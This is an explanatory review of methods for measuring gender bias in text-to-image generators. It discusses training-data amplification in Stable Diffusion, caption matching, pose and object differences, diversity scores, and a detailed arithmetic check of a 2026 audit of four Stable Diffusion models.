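Together, the two selections removed about two thirds of the apparent amplification. The reduction was 89% for the face template but only about 50% for the portrait template. Chance could explain the remaining amplification for the face and smiling templates, but not for the portrait and "at work" templates.

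The team then removed the mismatch by using the training captions as prompts, with ten images for each caption. The average amplification fell to 0.68 points. That figure is low partly because most of the captions mention gender, and the model depicted the stated gender 98.41% of the time. The result for captions that don't mention gender, 2.05 points, is more informative because the prompt doesn't determine which gender the model depicts.

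A model might pass this test by memorising its training images. To check, the team had GPT-3.5 Turbo reword the captions. With the reworded captions, amplification was 0.69 points across all captions and 2.49 points for those that didn't indicate gender, so memorising exact captions is unlikely to explain the close match.

### Occupations whose majority changed

The averages leave out every occupation that was mostly male in the training images and mostly female in the generated ones, or the reverse. Seshadri and colleagues argue that such cases fit neither amplification nor its opposite, because both terms apply only when the imbalance keeps its original direction. They say more research is needed to explain these reversals.

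The exclusions affect a large part of the data. With the face template and Stable Diffusion 1.4, the majority gender changed for 14 of the 62 occupations. Eight became mostly female, including surgeons and writers, and six became mostly male, including supervisors and graphic designers. The majority gender changed with all four templates for nine occupations.

The choice of formula matters a great deal in these cases. For surgeons, women made up 30.2% of the training images and 82.5% of the images from the face template. The skew from an even split grew from 19.8 to 32.5 points, and this change of +12.7 points would count as amplification even though the model reversed the imbalance. The original measure by Zhao and colleagues here uses the share of men, which fell from 69.8% to 17.5%, giving a result of −52.3 points.

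The published data make it possible to calculate the face template's average in three ways:

| Occupations and formula | Average amplification |
|---|---|
| 48 occupations with the same majority, either formula | 10.2 points |
| All 62, change in skew | 10.8 points |
| All 62, original formula | 1.1 points |

The last figure is an average in which opposite changes almost cancel out, so it doesn't mean that the model nearly matched its training data. Of the 48 occupations that kept the same majority, 41 became more lopsided, and large reversals in the 14 other occupations offset nearly all of those increases.

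Leaving out reversals can also inflate the average for fairly balanced jobs. If women make up 45% of the training images, a fall to 5% in the generated images counts as 40 points of amplification, while a rise to 95% is excluded. Selecting different captions changes the training shares and therefore which occupations count as reversals. The averages before and after each selection may then cover different jobs, which could account for some of the decline from 12.57 to 4.35 points.

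### What could explain the remaining amplification

Seshadri and colleagues suspect that subtler differences between captions and prompts explain some of the remaining 4.35 points. For example, captions can hint at gender through clothing or activities without using a gendered word. The model could also add skew of its own, and the study cannot separate these explanations.

Stable Diffusion's text encoder makes the problem harder. It is a version of CLIP that OpenAI trained on unreleased images and captions. If that data linked engineers with men, the encoder could pass the association on to the image model, and nobody could find its source in LAION. The paper acknowledges that outsiders cannot easily account for the encoder's effect without its training data.

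Generation settings are another possible cause. Seshadri and colleagues used a single guidance scale of 7.5 and 50 steps of noise removal. Roos and colleagues trained small models on data with known imbalances, including coloured digits and a set of face photographs in which most young people were women and most old people were men. When they changed only the settings, the same model produced output that was less skewed than its training data with weak guidance and few steps, but more skewed with strong guidance.

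Roos and colleagues also used Stable Diffusion 2.1 to generate images from the prompt "A portrait photo of a lawyer" with between 6 and 250 steps. The share of men ranged from 94.9% to 98.7% and tended to rise with the number of steps. This 3.8-point range is almost as large as the amplification left unexplained in the older models, although one occupation isn't enough to show that the number of steps explains that amplification. Roos and colleagues didn't compare the lawyers with LAION because they considered the matching procedure too complex for their purposes, so their results don't show whether any setting made the model more skewed than its training data.

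In *Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested diffusion models that used neither text nor guidance. They trained the models on collections of celebrity faces and fashion photographs that already had labels, so they didn't need to search for relevant training images. They generated 10,000 images at a time, then used a program to label both these images and real photographs from the same collection. For a group of fairly clear-cut facial attributes that included being male, the share of images with each attribute differed between the real and generated sets by 0.71 percentage points on average. For attributes that lie on a spectrum, such as looking young, the average difference was at least 3.25 points. Many faces are close to the dividing line for these attributes, so a slight change in the images can alter many labels.

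This makes it less likely that diffusion models greatly exaggerate gender imbalances just by learning from images. It doesn't rule out amplification when a model also has to interpret a prompt. Celebrity portraits are also much simpler than the web images used to train Stable Diffusion.

### Why neutral prompts still matter

The caption mismatch explains a skew, but users still see it because they do ask for "an engineer" without mentioning gender. For example, women might make up 25% of the engineers in the training images but only 10% of those in the results.

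Both descriptions of the engineer example are correct because they compare the output with different quantities. The share of women is 25% among all images of engineers and 10% among those whose captions mention an engineer but no gender. A text-to-image model learns which pictures go with which captions, so the 10% figure is the better reference for judging whether it has learned its data accurately. The 25% figure is more relevant to someone who wants neutral prompts to reflect the whole collection.

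Seshadri and colleagues don't think the mismatch between captions and prompts excuses the bias. They note that preserving a bias may be undesirable even without amplifying it, and that users are unlikely to write prompts identical to training captions. They recommend that people who prepare training data consider how users write prompts, and suggest rewriting captions to match.

In the engineer example, if a developer removed the gender words from the 500 captions that have them, all 1,000 captions would be neutral and 25% of their images would show women. A model that reproduced this data accurately would then draw 25% women for a neutral prompt. But it would have fewer examples of what "female engineer" means, so keeping both versions of each caption might be better. The team didn't train a model on rewritten captions, so the size of any improvement is unknown.

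### Newer studies of LAION

Choosing 500 captions per job was necessary because LAION has no gender labels. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* adds such labels to an earlier collection of about 400 million images. The study used a program to label almost 200 million detected people. The program labeled about 42% as men, 35% as women, and most of the rest as unclear. For each of many social categories, such as "sailor" or "homeowner", the study calculated the share of women among images that showed only women or only men. It then generated 100 images per category with Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.4.

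A straight line based on the share of women in the training data accounted for 64% of the variation in the gender balance of version 1.1's images and 63% for version 1.4. This is strong evidence that the training data shapes the gender balance of the images, but it doesn't measure amplification. Suppose three jobs have 20%, 50% and 80% women in the training data, and a model's images show 5%, 50% and 95%. A straight line fits these results perfectly, even though the model has moved two of the jobs 15 points further from an even split. The remaining variation in the study could come from indirect associations in the data, from chance or from amplification.

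The comparison also includes captions that mention gender, so it has the same mismatch as the simple comparison by Seshadri and colleagues. The two Stable Diffusion models were trained on parts of the later LAION-5B, which the authors expected to be similar to the earlier dataset. Still, researchers can request the gender labels and could use them to repeat the caption matching with far more than 500 images per job.

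The measured share of men in the training images depends on the labelling program, just as it does for the generated images. Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and Galar (2026), in *Unmasking LAION-5B*, used two programs to label 79,902 faces from the two main parts of LAION-5B. FairFace classified 57% to 61% of the faces as male, while DeepFace classified more than 70% as male. If a researcher used FairFace for the training images and DeepFace for the generated ones, a model that exactly reproduced the gender balance of its training data could appear to add about 10 percentage points of male skew. Using the same program for both sets avoids most of this problem.

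### Why the test needs open training data

Calculating the change in skew requires t, and caption matching also requires the text that accompanied each training image. Downloading a model isn't enough, because its weights don't come with a list of the images it was trained on. Outsiders therefore cannot run this test on most commercial models, whose developers keep their training data private.

Hosted products are also harder to test because they may rewrite the prompt, as Hammad and Sowah noticed with DALL-E. If the rewritten prompt mentions gender, it no longer matches the neutral captions that the researcher chose as a reference. The researcher would therefore need the rewritten prompts as well as the training data.

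Open datasets can also become harder to obtain over time. LAION publishes links to images, not the images, and the links gradually stop working. Dominguez-Catena and colleagues tried about a million links and retrieved 464,161 images, or 46%. LAION also withdrew the dataset in 2023 after researchers found harmful content in it, and released a cleaned version in 2024. Anyone repeating the 2023 study today would have to use a different set of images, and the missing images may differ in gender balance from the rest.

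Nobody seems to have repeated the full caption-matching test on a newer text-to-image model. The figures of 12.57 and 4.35 points describe Stable Diffusion 1.4, a model from 2022, and do not show whether current models amplify their training data. A developer with private data could run the test internally and publish the results for each occupation without releasing any images. Outsiders would have to trust the developer's choice of captions and labels, but they could compare the published training shares with their own counts of generated images.

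## What the share of women leaves out

An image generator can draw women and men equally often and still portray them very differently. The pictures might show women only as assistants, or repeat the same young woman every time, and the share of women would still be 50%. Detecting these differences requires further measurements, most of which take more work than counting.

### Two people in one picture

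Many counts, including the one by Girrbach and colleagues, leave out pictures of a woman and a man together. Counting everyone in those pictures would still not show which of the two is the boss.

Wan and Chang (2024) studied such pictures in *The Male CEO and the Female Assistant*. They paired each of 20 male-stereotyped occupations with each of 20 female-stereotyped ones and asked for, say, "one CEO on the left and one assistant on the right". They used every pair in both orders, which gave 800 prompts. For comparison, they generated three images of each occupation alone. Stable Diffusion 2 mostly failed to draw the two people, so the results cover only DALL-E 3, a model from 2023.

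Three online workers labelled each person. A person counted as +1 if their perceived gender matched the stereotype and −1 if it didn't, and the score s is the average times 100. This means that 50 + s/2 percent of the people matched the stereotype. Converted to percentages of women, the results are:

| Occupations | One person per image | Two people per image |
|---|---|---|
| Female-stereotyped | 75% | 72.5% |
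| Male-stereotyped | 65% | 25.1% |
| All | 70% | 48.8% |

Women make up almost exactly half of the people in the two-person pictures, but their share of the male-stereotyped jobs fell by 40 percentage points when the other person had a female-stereotyped job. The single-person figures rest on only 60 images per group, but their margin of error of about 12 points is far too small to explain the drop.

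A smaller test with 216 images paired senior and junior roles in the same field, such as an accounting manager and an accounting assistant. Women made up 64% of the senior figures shown alone and 40% of those shown with a junior colleague. The overall share of women in the paired images was again close to parity, at 49%.

Prompt rewriting might explain part of the difference, if the language model that revised DALL-E 3's prompts was more likely to add "female" when a prompt described a chief executive alone. The study didn't test this. Wan and Chang did add a clause to the paired prompts saying that anyone could hold either job regardless of gender. For the senior and junior roles, this slightly reversed the stereotype.

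To catch this kind of bias, a researcher has to calculate the share of women in each role from pictures of two people. Covering 40 occupations takes 40 prompts when each appears alone, but 800 in these pairs. The labels must also record which person has which role. BLIP, the predecessor of BLIP-2, agreed with the human labels hardly better than chance on these images, although FairFace did well. The human labellers earned $0.10 per image, so labelling 800 images would cost $240 if each of the three received that rate.

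### Smiles, head angles and the size of the face

The share of women in generated images also does not measure expression or pose. *Smiling Women Pitching Down* (2023) examined 15,300 DALL-E 2 images of 153 occupations. The model tended to show more women than men smiling and with their heads angled downwards, particularly in mostly female occupations. These differences were larger than in Google Images.

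In *The Digital Mirror*, Leppalampi, Hyrynsalmi and Vanhala (2026) recorded smiles in 602 images of students, professors and people at work. The published totals and percentages imply these counts:

| Generator | Women | Men | Share of women | Women smiling | Men smiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideogram | 153 | 138 | 52.6% | 74.5% | 33.3% |
| DALL-E 3 | 39 | 272 | 12.5% | 66.7% | 27.6% |

Ideogram was close to parity overall and DALL-E 3 was very far from it, yet the gap in smiling between women and men was about 40 percentage points for both. Differences between jobs may explain some of that gap. If receptionists smile more than welders in the images, and more of the receptionists are women, women will smile more overall even if women and men smile equally often within each job.

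Weinmann, Messingschlager and Appel (2026), in *Gender bias in text-to-image generative artificial intelligence*, avoided this problem by leaving jobs out. They registered their hypotheses in advance and used DALL-E 3, Midjourney 6.1 and Stable Diffusion XL to generate 1,344 portraits. They generated the portraits in two rounds, four weeks apart, in March and early April 2025, to reduce the risk of measuring a short-lived quirk. The table shows the percentage of women for three of their prompts, with 64 images per cell.

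| Platform | "person" | "warm person" | "competent person" |
|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 3 | 48.4 | 45.3 | 28.1 |
| Midjourney 6.1 | 84.4 | 87.5 | 42.2 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 87.5 | 81.3 | 0.0 |

The team had predicted that "person" would produce mostly men, but two of the platforms produced mostly women. Adding "competent" to the prompt reduced the share of women on every platform, so a balanced result for "person" doesn't mean the result for "competent person" will be balanced too.

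To compare poses, the team generated another 768 portraits of "a man" or "a woman" and used software to locate points on each face. On average, men's faces filled about 13% of the image and women's about 10%. Earlier research links a less prominent face with less attention to a person's mind and more to their body. Women's heads tilted sideways by an average of 7.7 degrees, compared with 5.6 for men.

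Both differences were largest for DALL-E 3, the only platform with a balanced share of women for "person". Stable Diffusion XL had the least balanced share and showed no difference in face size. A researcher who ranked the three platforms by distance from parity would therefore learn little about how they pose women and men.

The evidence on smiling is weaker. The team had planned to count smiles, but everyone smiled in DALL-E 3's portraits and almost nobody did in Midjourney's. They instead measured how much smiling people's lips curved, and found that women's smiles were more intense on both remaining platforms.

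Weinmann and colleagues count any significant difference between the genders as bias. But women also smile more than men in real photographs, including a century of school yearbooks, so the generators may only be reproducing an existing difference. Testing whether they exaggerate it requires a set of comparable photographs, just as testing the generated share of women requires labour statistics.

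Software can measure head tilt and face size easily, and the team checked its measurements by hand on 30 images. Generating enough images of each gender takes more work. If the prompts name the gender, about 128 images of each, or 256 in total, give an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the one in head tilt (0.35 standard deviations). A neutral prompt that produces 10% women would need about 710 images for the same chance.

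### Objects and surroundings

A model might show female surgeons at a desk and male surgeons operating. Wu, Nakashima and Garcia (2024), in *Stable Diffusion Exposed*, tested for such differences with about 73,000 sets of three prompts, most of them adapted from photo captions. The prompts in a set differ only in the word for the person, such as "a person playing an instrument" with "person" replaced by "man" or "woman". All three prompts in a set used the same seed, so the change of word explains any difference between the images.

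The team ran the prompts on three early versions of Stable Diffusion and used detection programs to list the objects in each picture. If an object appears C_m times in the images for "man" and C_f times in an equal number of images for "woman", its bias score is

C_m / (C_m + C_f).

A score of 0.5 means the object appears equally often whether the prompt says "man" or "woman". In images Stable Diffusion 2.0 generated from one set of captions, "family" scored 0.11, "meal" 0.25 and "child" 0.31, while "golfer" scored 0.86 and "baseball team" 0.91. The detector found a family about eight times as often when the prompt said "woman" as when it said "man".

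Objects the prompt named appeared at similar rates for both genders in most tests. The differences were mainly in details the prompt left open, which fits the argument by Hutchinson and colleagues that models fill such gaps with learned correlations.

Images for "person" were also closer in layout to images for "man" than to images for "woman". In one test of Stable Diffusion 1.4, they scored 0.543 when compared with images for "man" and 0.516 when compared with images for "woman", on a scale where 1 means two pictures have identical structure. The difference is small, but it had the same direction in every model and set of captions. Part of it may reflect the share of women in the generated images, because if "person" usually produces a man, the picture will resemble the one for "man".

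The object results depend on the detector. When people checked 100 images, they found that the detector had reported only eight things they couldn't see, but had missed others, including "woman" ten times. The check covered only objects named in the prompts, whereas most of the gender differences involved unnamed ones. Some of the "objects" are also labels for people, so a detector with its own stereotypes might label a man with a golf club "golfer" but use "woman" for a woman with one.

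For surgeons, the extra measurement would be a count of the scalpels, desks and patients shown with women and with men. This requires running an object detector on every image, and testing hundreds of objects will turn up some differences by chance. Someone also has to decide which differences matter. Wu and colleagues suggest that linking women with dresses may be harmless, but linking them with kitchens may not be.

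Kolli and colleagues kept the job the same and varied the setting, placing people from 92 occupations in settings that matched the job and in unrelated ones. Across four open models, nurses were women in 99% of images and mechanics were men in at least 94%, with little change between settings. The researchers chose these examples to illustrate stable associations, so the gender shown for less stereotyped jobs may depend more on the setting.

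### The same man and the same woman

Suppose a model draws 100 surgeons by alternating between two faces, one female and one male. The share of women is 50%, but the images show only two different people. Dehdashtian and colleagues raise this problem and propose a measure of variation called the Weighted Alignment Score (WALS).

The calculation starts by turning every image into a vector with CLIP. A standard technique, singular value decomposition, then finds the main directions in which the vectors spread out and a number for the size of each spread. The attribute needs a direction as well, which comes from subtracting the CLIP vector for "a photo of a woman" from the one for "a photo of a man". The score is the average match between the attribute's direction and the directions of spread, weighted by size:

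WALS = sum of σᵢ × |d · uᵢ| / sum of σᵢ,

where d is the attribute's direction, uᵢ is a direction of spread and σᵢ is its size. (The published formula lacks the absolute value bars, but without them the result would depend on the arbitrary sign of each uᵢ.) A higher score should mean more variety in that attribute.

The team applied the score to pictures of Indian, Iranian and Mexican people, looking at attributes such as beards and hats. Stable Diffusion 3 reduced some stereotypes compared with an older version, but its images tended to vary less, which a stereotype score alone would not have shown.

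For gender, however, WALS doesn't catch the two alternating faces. Ignore what all the images have in common, and suppose the two faces differ only in gender. All the spread then lies along the attribute's direction, and the score is 1, the maximum. If age, hair and background also varied, each as much as gender and in unrelated directions, the score would be

(1 × 1 + 1 × 0 + 1 × 0 + 1 × 0) / 4 = 0.25.

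The more varied set gets the lower score, because WALS measures how much of the variation concerns gender.

A simpler check compares women only with other women, and men only with other men. The researcher averages the similarity of the CLIP vectors over every pair, which gives 1 if all the pictures are identical. Fifty women form 1,225 pairs, which take very little computing, and a team that labels images with CLIP already has the vectors. Interpreting the result is harder, because similar backgrounds also raise the average and the researcher needs real photographs to know how alike surgeons normally look. As a quick visual alternative, Weinmann and colleagues aligned and overlaid the faces from each prompt. A sharp average face indicated that the portraits were very similar.

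### Gender combined with age or ethnicity

Two balanced proportions can hide a completely unbalanced combination. In this invented set of 100 surgeons, half are women and half are 40 or older, but there are no older women and no younger men:

| | Under 40 | 40 or older |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 50 | 0 |
| Men | 0 | 50 |

*Bias in Generative AI* (2024) found a milder version of this pattern in real output. Men looked older than women on average in images from all three generators it tested.

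In the newer test by Kolli and colleagues, almost everyone fell into the same age range. The concentration score for age was 0.978, where 1 means that every image has the same label. Men could still look older than women within one broad range. GPT-5-mini, a vision-language model, labelled 30 attributes in 66,240 images, and its labels matched the consensus of three human checkers about 83% of the time on a sample of 1,200. The concentration score treats each attribute separately, so it would not show the pattern in the table above. But once the images are labelled, cross-tabulating gender and age takes almost no extra work.

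Adding a nationality to the prompt can also change the gender split. Dehdashtian and colleagues found these percentages of women:

| Model | Doctor | Indian doctor | Iranian doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2 | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 22 | 2 | 0 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 7 | 0 | 0 |

Stable Diffusion 3 looks like an improvement for "doctor", but the improvement disappears when the prompt names either nationality. The researchers suspect that the developers balanced the training data for doctors but not for every combination, though they have no direct evidence of what the developers did. The researchers consider balancing every combination infeasible.

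Measuring combinations of gender and ethnicity from neutral prompts takes many images because some groups rarely appear. In the German and English test by Klassert and colleagues, FairFace labelled only 4% of the faces that FLUX.1-dev generated from English prompts as Black. Collecting 100 such faces would take about 2,500 images, and the share of women among them would still have a margin of error of up to 10 percentage points. Naming the group in the prompt requires fewer images but no longer measures what a neutral prompt produces. Either way, labelling ethnicity by appearance adds errors and raises the same objections as labelling gender.

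### Whether people agree with the measurements

Klassert and colleagues also compared their measurements with people's judgements. Visitors to a website saw a job prompt and up to four images from each of two models, and voted on which model did better on bias, image quality and match to the prompt. The study collected 459 such contests in a month and converted the votes into ratings with a version of the Elo system used in chess. These are the results for English prompts, where a higher rating means that voters considered the model less biased:

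| Model | Gender balance | Faces labelled white | Rating for bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midjourney 6.1 | More men | 70% | 1061 |
| DALL-E 3 | About equal | 43% | 1050 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | More men | 68% | 1033 |
| FLUX.1-dev | More women | 87% | 954 |
| Playground 2.5 | More men | 91% | 902 |

DALL-E 3 had the smallest average distance from parity and the best rating when the team combined English and German votes. On English votes alone, Midjourney had the best rating despite its tilt towards men. Its 11-point lead over DALL-E 3 means little, because it corresponds to winning about 52% of contests between the two, and each model appeared in only about 100 English contests.

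FLUX's images for the plain English job prompts were almost evenly split between women and men, yet voters rated it well below Midjourney. Voters judged gender and ethnicity together, and their ratings follow the share of white faces more closely than the gender balance. With only five models, this is weak evidence at most, but if the pattern holds, it would explain why a gender measure predicted the votes so poorly.

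The disagreement doesn't show that distance from parity is a bad measure. The study defined bias for voters in terms of society's expectations, which may differ from an even split. Four images are also too few to judge a proportion by eye, since a balanced model would show four people of the same gender one time in eight.

A better test would include a separate question about gender and collect many more votes. It takes about 385 votes to estimate, to within 5 percentage points, how often one model beats another. Five models form ten pairs, so a full comparison would need about 3,850 votes on gender alone.

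## A 2026 audit of four Stable Diffusion models, checked step by step

Gupta and Brown published their audit in September 2026 and included enough numbers for readers to check most of its conclusions with a calculator. They tested Stable Diffusion 1.5, 2.1, XL (usually called SDXL) and 3 Medium, which date from 2022 to 2024. They did not test later versions because their hardware could not run them.

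The audit put 20 occupations into five templates: "a photo of a …", "a professional photograph of a … at work", "a realistic image of a … in a workplace setting", "a person working as a …" and "a headshot of a …". Each prompt ran with the same 20 seeds on every model, so 4 models × 20 occupations × 5 templates × 20 seeds gave 8,000 images, or 100 for each occupation on each model. DeepFace, a free face-analysis program, labelled them all. Ten of the occupations count as historically male and ten as historically female ("male-coded" and "female-coded" below).

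Men made up 76.4% of the people in the images. The last column shows prompt sensitivity, which is the standard deviation of the share of men across the five templates, averaged over the jobs.

| Model | Men | Mean workforce gap | Mean distance from parity | Prompt sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 77.0% | −27.1 | 28.9 | 9.6 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 77.3% | −27.6 | 31.5 | 12.0 |
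| SDXL | 81.0% | −31.2 | 32.5 | 12.0 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 70.1% | −20.4 | 29.1 | 13.3 |

SDXL is the most skewed model on the first three measures. Gupta and Brown conclude that newer models are not reliably fairer.

Unlike many others, the study gives margins of error, marks the 16 of 80 results too close to 50% to call, corrects its ten significance tests for multiple testing, and discusses the three jobs that are hard to match to official categories. The correction, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, limits the expected share of false alarms among results called significant, and nine of the ten tests pass after it.

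### Checking the arithmetic

The printed 95% interval for the overall share of men is 75.1% to 78.7%. The simple formula gives

76.4 ± 1.96 × √(76.4 × 23.6 / 8,000) = 76.4 ± 0.9,

or 75.5% to 77.3%. The printed interval is twice as wide and its midpoint is 76.9%, not 76.4%. It fits the 2,000 images from Stable Diffusion 1.5 alone, so the authors probably copied the wrong line of output. The slip does no harm, since both intervals are far from 50%.

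The 76.4% also depends on the choice of jobs, which matters more and isn't reflected in any interval calculated from the images. Men made up 57.6% of the images for female-coded jobs, which implies 95.2% for male-coded ones. With fifteen female-coded jobs and five male-coded ones, the same models would have produced about 67% men.

For a fixed list of jobs, the mean gap can be calculated from the overall share of women. This gives gaps of −27.35, −27.65, −31.35 and −20.45 for the four models, all within 0.3 points of the printed values. The ranking by workforce gap therefore repeats the ranking by share of men and isn't independent evidence for it.

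Besides the −62 for social workers, which should be −60, several statements don't match the paper's own numbers:

- The abstract says that models underrepresent women by 20 to 46 points on average. Over all the jobs the range is 20 to 31, and the 46 comes from SDXL's female-coded jobs alone.
- The paper lists six female-coded jobs as clearly majority-male in all four models. Only cleaners qualify. Teachers and social workers were 45% male in Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, librarians were as low as 33% in one model, and the lowest results for florists and hair stylists (51% and 52%) are too close to call. The reference for cleaners is 46% women, so the one job that qualifies has a slight male majority in the workforce too.
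- A side test of OpenAI's GPT Image 1 reports 68.5% men in 100 images, which is impossible. The results for the five jobs average 70%.

The side test has deeper problems. It used one template and 20 images per job, and Gupta and Brown chose the five jobs after seeing the other models' results. They describe these jobs as the most stereotyped, but images of nurses, at 35% to 42% men, were among the least lopsided. They call the comparison exploratory, and it cannot support firmer conclusions.

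### Where the shortage of women comes from

The paper gives the mean gap for all the jobs and for the female-coded half, and the other half follows from these. For Stable Diffusion 3 Medium it is

2 × (−20.4) − (−26.0) = −14.8 points.

| Model | Gap in female-coded jobs | Implied gap in male-coded jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | −41.1 | −13.1 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | −39.8 | −15.4 |
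| SDXL | −45.9 | −16.5 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | −26.0 | −14.8 |

Only the right-hand column shows exaggeration, although Gupta and Brown call all of this amplification. In the male-coded jobs, women average 19.8% of the workforce and about 5% of Stable Diffusion 3 Medium's images, so a large male majority became larger. In the female-coded jobs, women average 80.9% of the workforce and about 55% of the images, so the model shrank the female majority. The older models reversed it. Between 64% and 76% of each model's mean gap comes from shrinking or reversing the majority in female-coded jobs.

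The line through the two groups' averages has a slope of about 0.8 for Stable Diffusion 3 Medium and 0.5 for SDXL. Both slopes are below 1, so as measured, the models mainly tilt towards men and weaken the differences between jobs.

Even the averages for male-coded jobs reflect more than exaggeration of an existing imbalance. The paper counts scientists as male-coded although the reference is 48% women, and their gap of 30 to 47 points accounts for 3 to 5 points of each average. The three older models drew 12% to 20% of pilots as women, although the job is only 9% women. The paper overlooks the pilot results when it concludes that models make jobs look more male "without exception."

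The split also shows that from SDXL to Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, the newest model, the share of women in images of female-coded jobs rose from 34.5% to 54.8%, while the gap in male-coded jobs moved by less than two points. If the labels are right, this is an improvement when compared with the actual workforce. But the newest model's average distance from parity is 29.1 points, slightly above the 28.9 of Stable Diffusion 1.5, the oldest. Whether the newest model is fairer therefore depends on the measure, and the paper deserves credit for reporting both.

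### Wording effects and chance

Gupta and Brown found that prompt sensitivity rose from 9.6 points in the oldest model to 13.3 in the newest, and concluded that more capable models are less consistent across wordings. But each template has only 20 images per job, so the shares would differ by chance even if wording had no effect.

Suppose a model draws 60% women for a job whatever the template. Five batches of 20 images might contain 10, 11, 12, 13 and 15 women. The standard deviation of the percentages of women in those batches is 9.6 points, the same as the reported average for Stable Diffusion 1.5.

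The spread from chance is √(p(100 − p) / 20) points, where p is the percentage of men. It is 11.2 points at 50% and 9.5 points at 76%. Applying either figure to all the jobs slightly overstates the role of chance, making it seem to explain nearly all the variation, because jobs near 100% men have almost no room to vary. Calculated separately, the spread from chance is about 5 points for the male-coded jobs and 11 for the female-coded ones, an average of 8. Differences between jobs within each half lower that average slightly further.

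Chance and wording effects combine as squares, so a rough estimate of the wording effect is

√(13.3² − 8²) = 10.6 points

for Stable Diffusion 3 Medium and √(9.6² − 8²) = 5.3 points for version 1.5. Wording probably does matter, and probably more in the newest model. The averages themselves have a standard error of roughly one point, however, so the step from 12.0 to 13.3 could be luck.

Another of the paper's findings looks weaker. Sensitivity was higher for female-coded jobs in every model, and Gupta and Brown take this as a sign that the models have learned less stable representations of those jobs. But chance alone would produce the same pattern, with 11 points for female-coded jobs and 5 for the others.

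Because the templates use the same seeds, the five shares can rise and fall together and differ less by chance than the formula assumes. With a correlation of 0.5 between templates, the chance spread would drop from 8 points to about 5.7, so wording would account for more of the observed spread. The paper doesn't report results by seed, so the correlation is unknown. Shared seeds also don't remove chance entirely. A new wording may change the image from seed 3 from a man to a woman and the image from seed 8 from a woman to a man, and 20 seeds are too few to show whether such changes would balance out over many seeds.

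More images per template would show whether the spread between templates is due to chance. With 400 images per template, the standard deviation from chance alone is at most 2.5 percentage points. In the older four-template test by Seshadri and colleagues, which used up to 500 images per template, the shares for attorneys had a standard deviation of 23 points, which chance cannot explain.

Wording also affects the margin of error for a single job. The paper's margin of 9.8 points is correct for these five templates taken together. The margin for a claim about the job under any neutral wording is 16.5 points (2.78 × 13.3 / √5), based on the standard deviation of 13.3 points across the five templates.

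### Whether DeepFace recognises women

One author labelled 50 random images by eye and agreed with DeepFace on 48, so the true error rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 13.5%. If it were 13.5% and every error were a woman labelled as a man, the share of men would fall from 76.4% to 62.9%, still a clear majority.

Labelling errors could more easily overturn the finding about female-coded jobs. About 90% of the images labelled as women are in that half of the list, so women mislabelled as men would mostly be there too. The observed error rate of 4% would mean 320 errors in 8,000 images. If all 320 were women in female-coded jobs mislabelled as men, the share of men there would drop from 57.6% to 49.6%, and the reported male majority would disappear.

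Gupta and Brown argue that only an implausibly large, one-sided error could overturn their main findings. DeepFace would have to mislabel just over half of the women as men to turn an even split into 76.4% men. DeepFace's documentation gives its gender model an accuracy of 97.44%, but Doh and Karagianni (2024) found much lower accuracy for women in *My Kind of Woman*. They ran the program on about 2,300 faces that Stable Diffusion 2.1, one of the four models in the audit, generated from prompts for attractive or unattractive men and women. DeepFace labelled at least 99% of the men correctly, but only 67.5% of the "attractive" women and 21.2% of the "unattractive" ones. Amazon's commercial program recognised 100% and 89% of the same women, so the pictures were not the main cause of DeepFace's errors.

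Using the error rates for "attractive" women, the error formula raises the audit's share of women from 23.6% to about 34%, and the share in female-coded jobs from 42.4% to about 63%. The hand check is evidence against an error this large but can't exclude it. With such an error, the check would be expected to find about six disagreements in the 50 images, and it would find two or fewer about 6% of the time.

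The results for nurses are the clearest warning that DeepFace's labels may be wrong. DeepFace labelled only 58% to 65% of the nurses as women. Wu, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Image-Perfect Imperfections*, labelled images from the three older models with two other programs, settled disagreements by eye, and classified every nurse as a woman.

Face detection may be part of the problem. Gupta and Brown switched off the setting that makes DeepFace stop when it finds no face. With the setting off, if DeepFace finds no face, it treats the whole picture as the face and sets the confidence score to zero. They state that all 8,100 images, including those from GPT Image 1, had detected faces. But DeepFace returns a label either way, so a complete set of labels isn't evidence that it found a face in every image. The confidence scores reported with the labels would be evidence, but Gupta and Brown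 don't mention them. DeepFace is more likely to miss faces in the "at work" and "workplace" pictures, where people tend to be smaller, so missed faces could also be mistaken for an effect of wording.

### SDXL at half its normal width

All four models produced images of 512 × 512 pixels. That size suits Stable Diffusion 1.5, whose developers discarded smaller training images, according to *SDXL* (2023), the technical report on the later model. For SDXL, Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion XL*, the documentation for the software used in the audit, gives 1,024 × 1,024 as the default for best results, though it says users can try 512 × 512. A tutorial from Jetson AI Lab warns that the smaller size often makes SDXL's pictures simpler or more cartoonish. The paper calls its settings defaults, but that is wrong for SDXL, the model it ranks as most biased. The researchers may have had little choice,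 because their graphics card had only 8 GB of memory.

AlDahoul, Rahwan and Zaki (2024), in *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization*, generated 10,000 images per job with SDXL. The table gives the percentage of women, or a range where Gupta and Brown print only a range for the three older models.

| Job | Gupta and Brown, 512 pixels | AlDahoul and colleagues, 1,024 pixels |
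|---|---|---|
| Nurse | 60 | 99.3 |
| Teacher | 17–24 | 35.2 |
| Pilot | 12–20 | 0.5 |
| Cleaner | 9 | 10.1 |
| Programmer | 3 | 0.6 |
| Firefighter | 2 | 0.0 |

The full-size images are more stereotyped, with more women among the nurses and fewer among the pilots. DeepFace may have mistaken some women for men, which could explain the difference for nurses. That error can't explain the difference for pilots, and DeepFace rarely made the opposite one in the test by Doh and Karagianni. Image size is one possible cause, but AlDahoul and colleagues also asked for close-up headshots, used weaker guidance and trained their own labelling program. Rerunning SDXL at 1,024 pixels with the audit's prompts and labelling method would isolate the effect of size.

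### Which conclusions survive

The shortage of women in the programmer images remains after every check. DeepFace detected women in at most 3% of them. In the test by Doh and Karagianni, it recognised an average of only 21.2% of "unattractive" women. Even at that rate, the corrected share of female programmers would be about 14%, against 22% in the workforce. The overall male majority also remains, though it describes only these 20 jobs.

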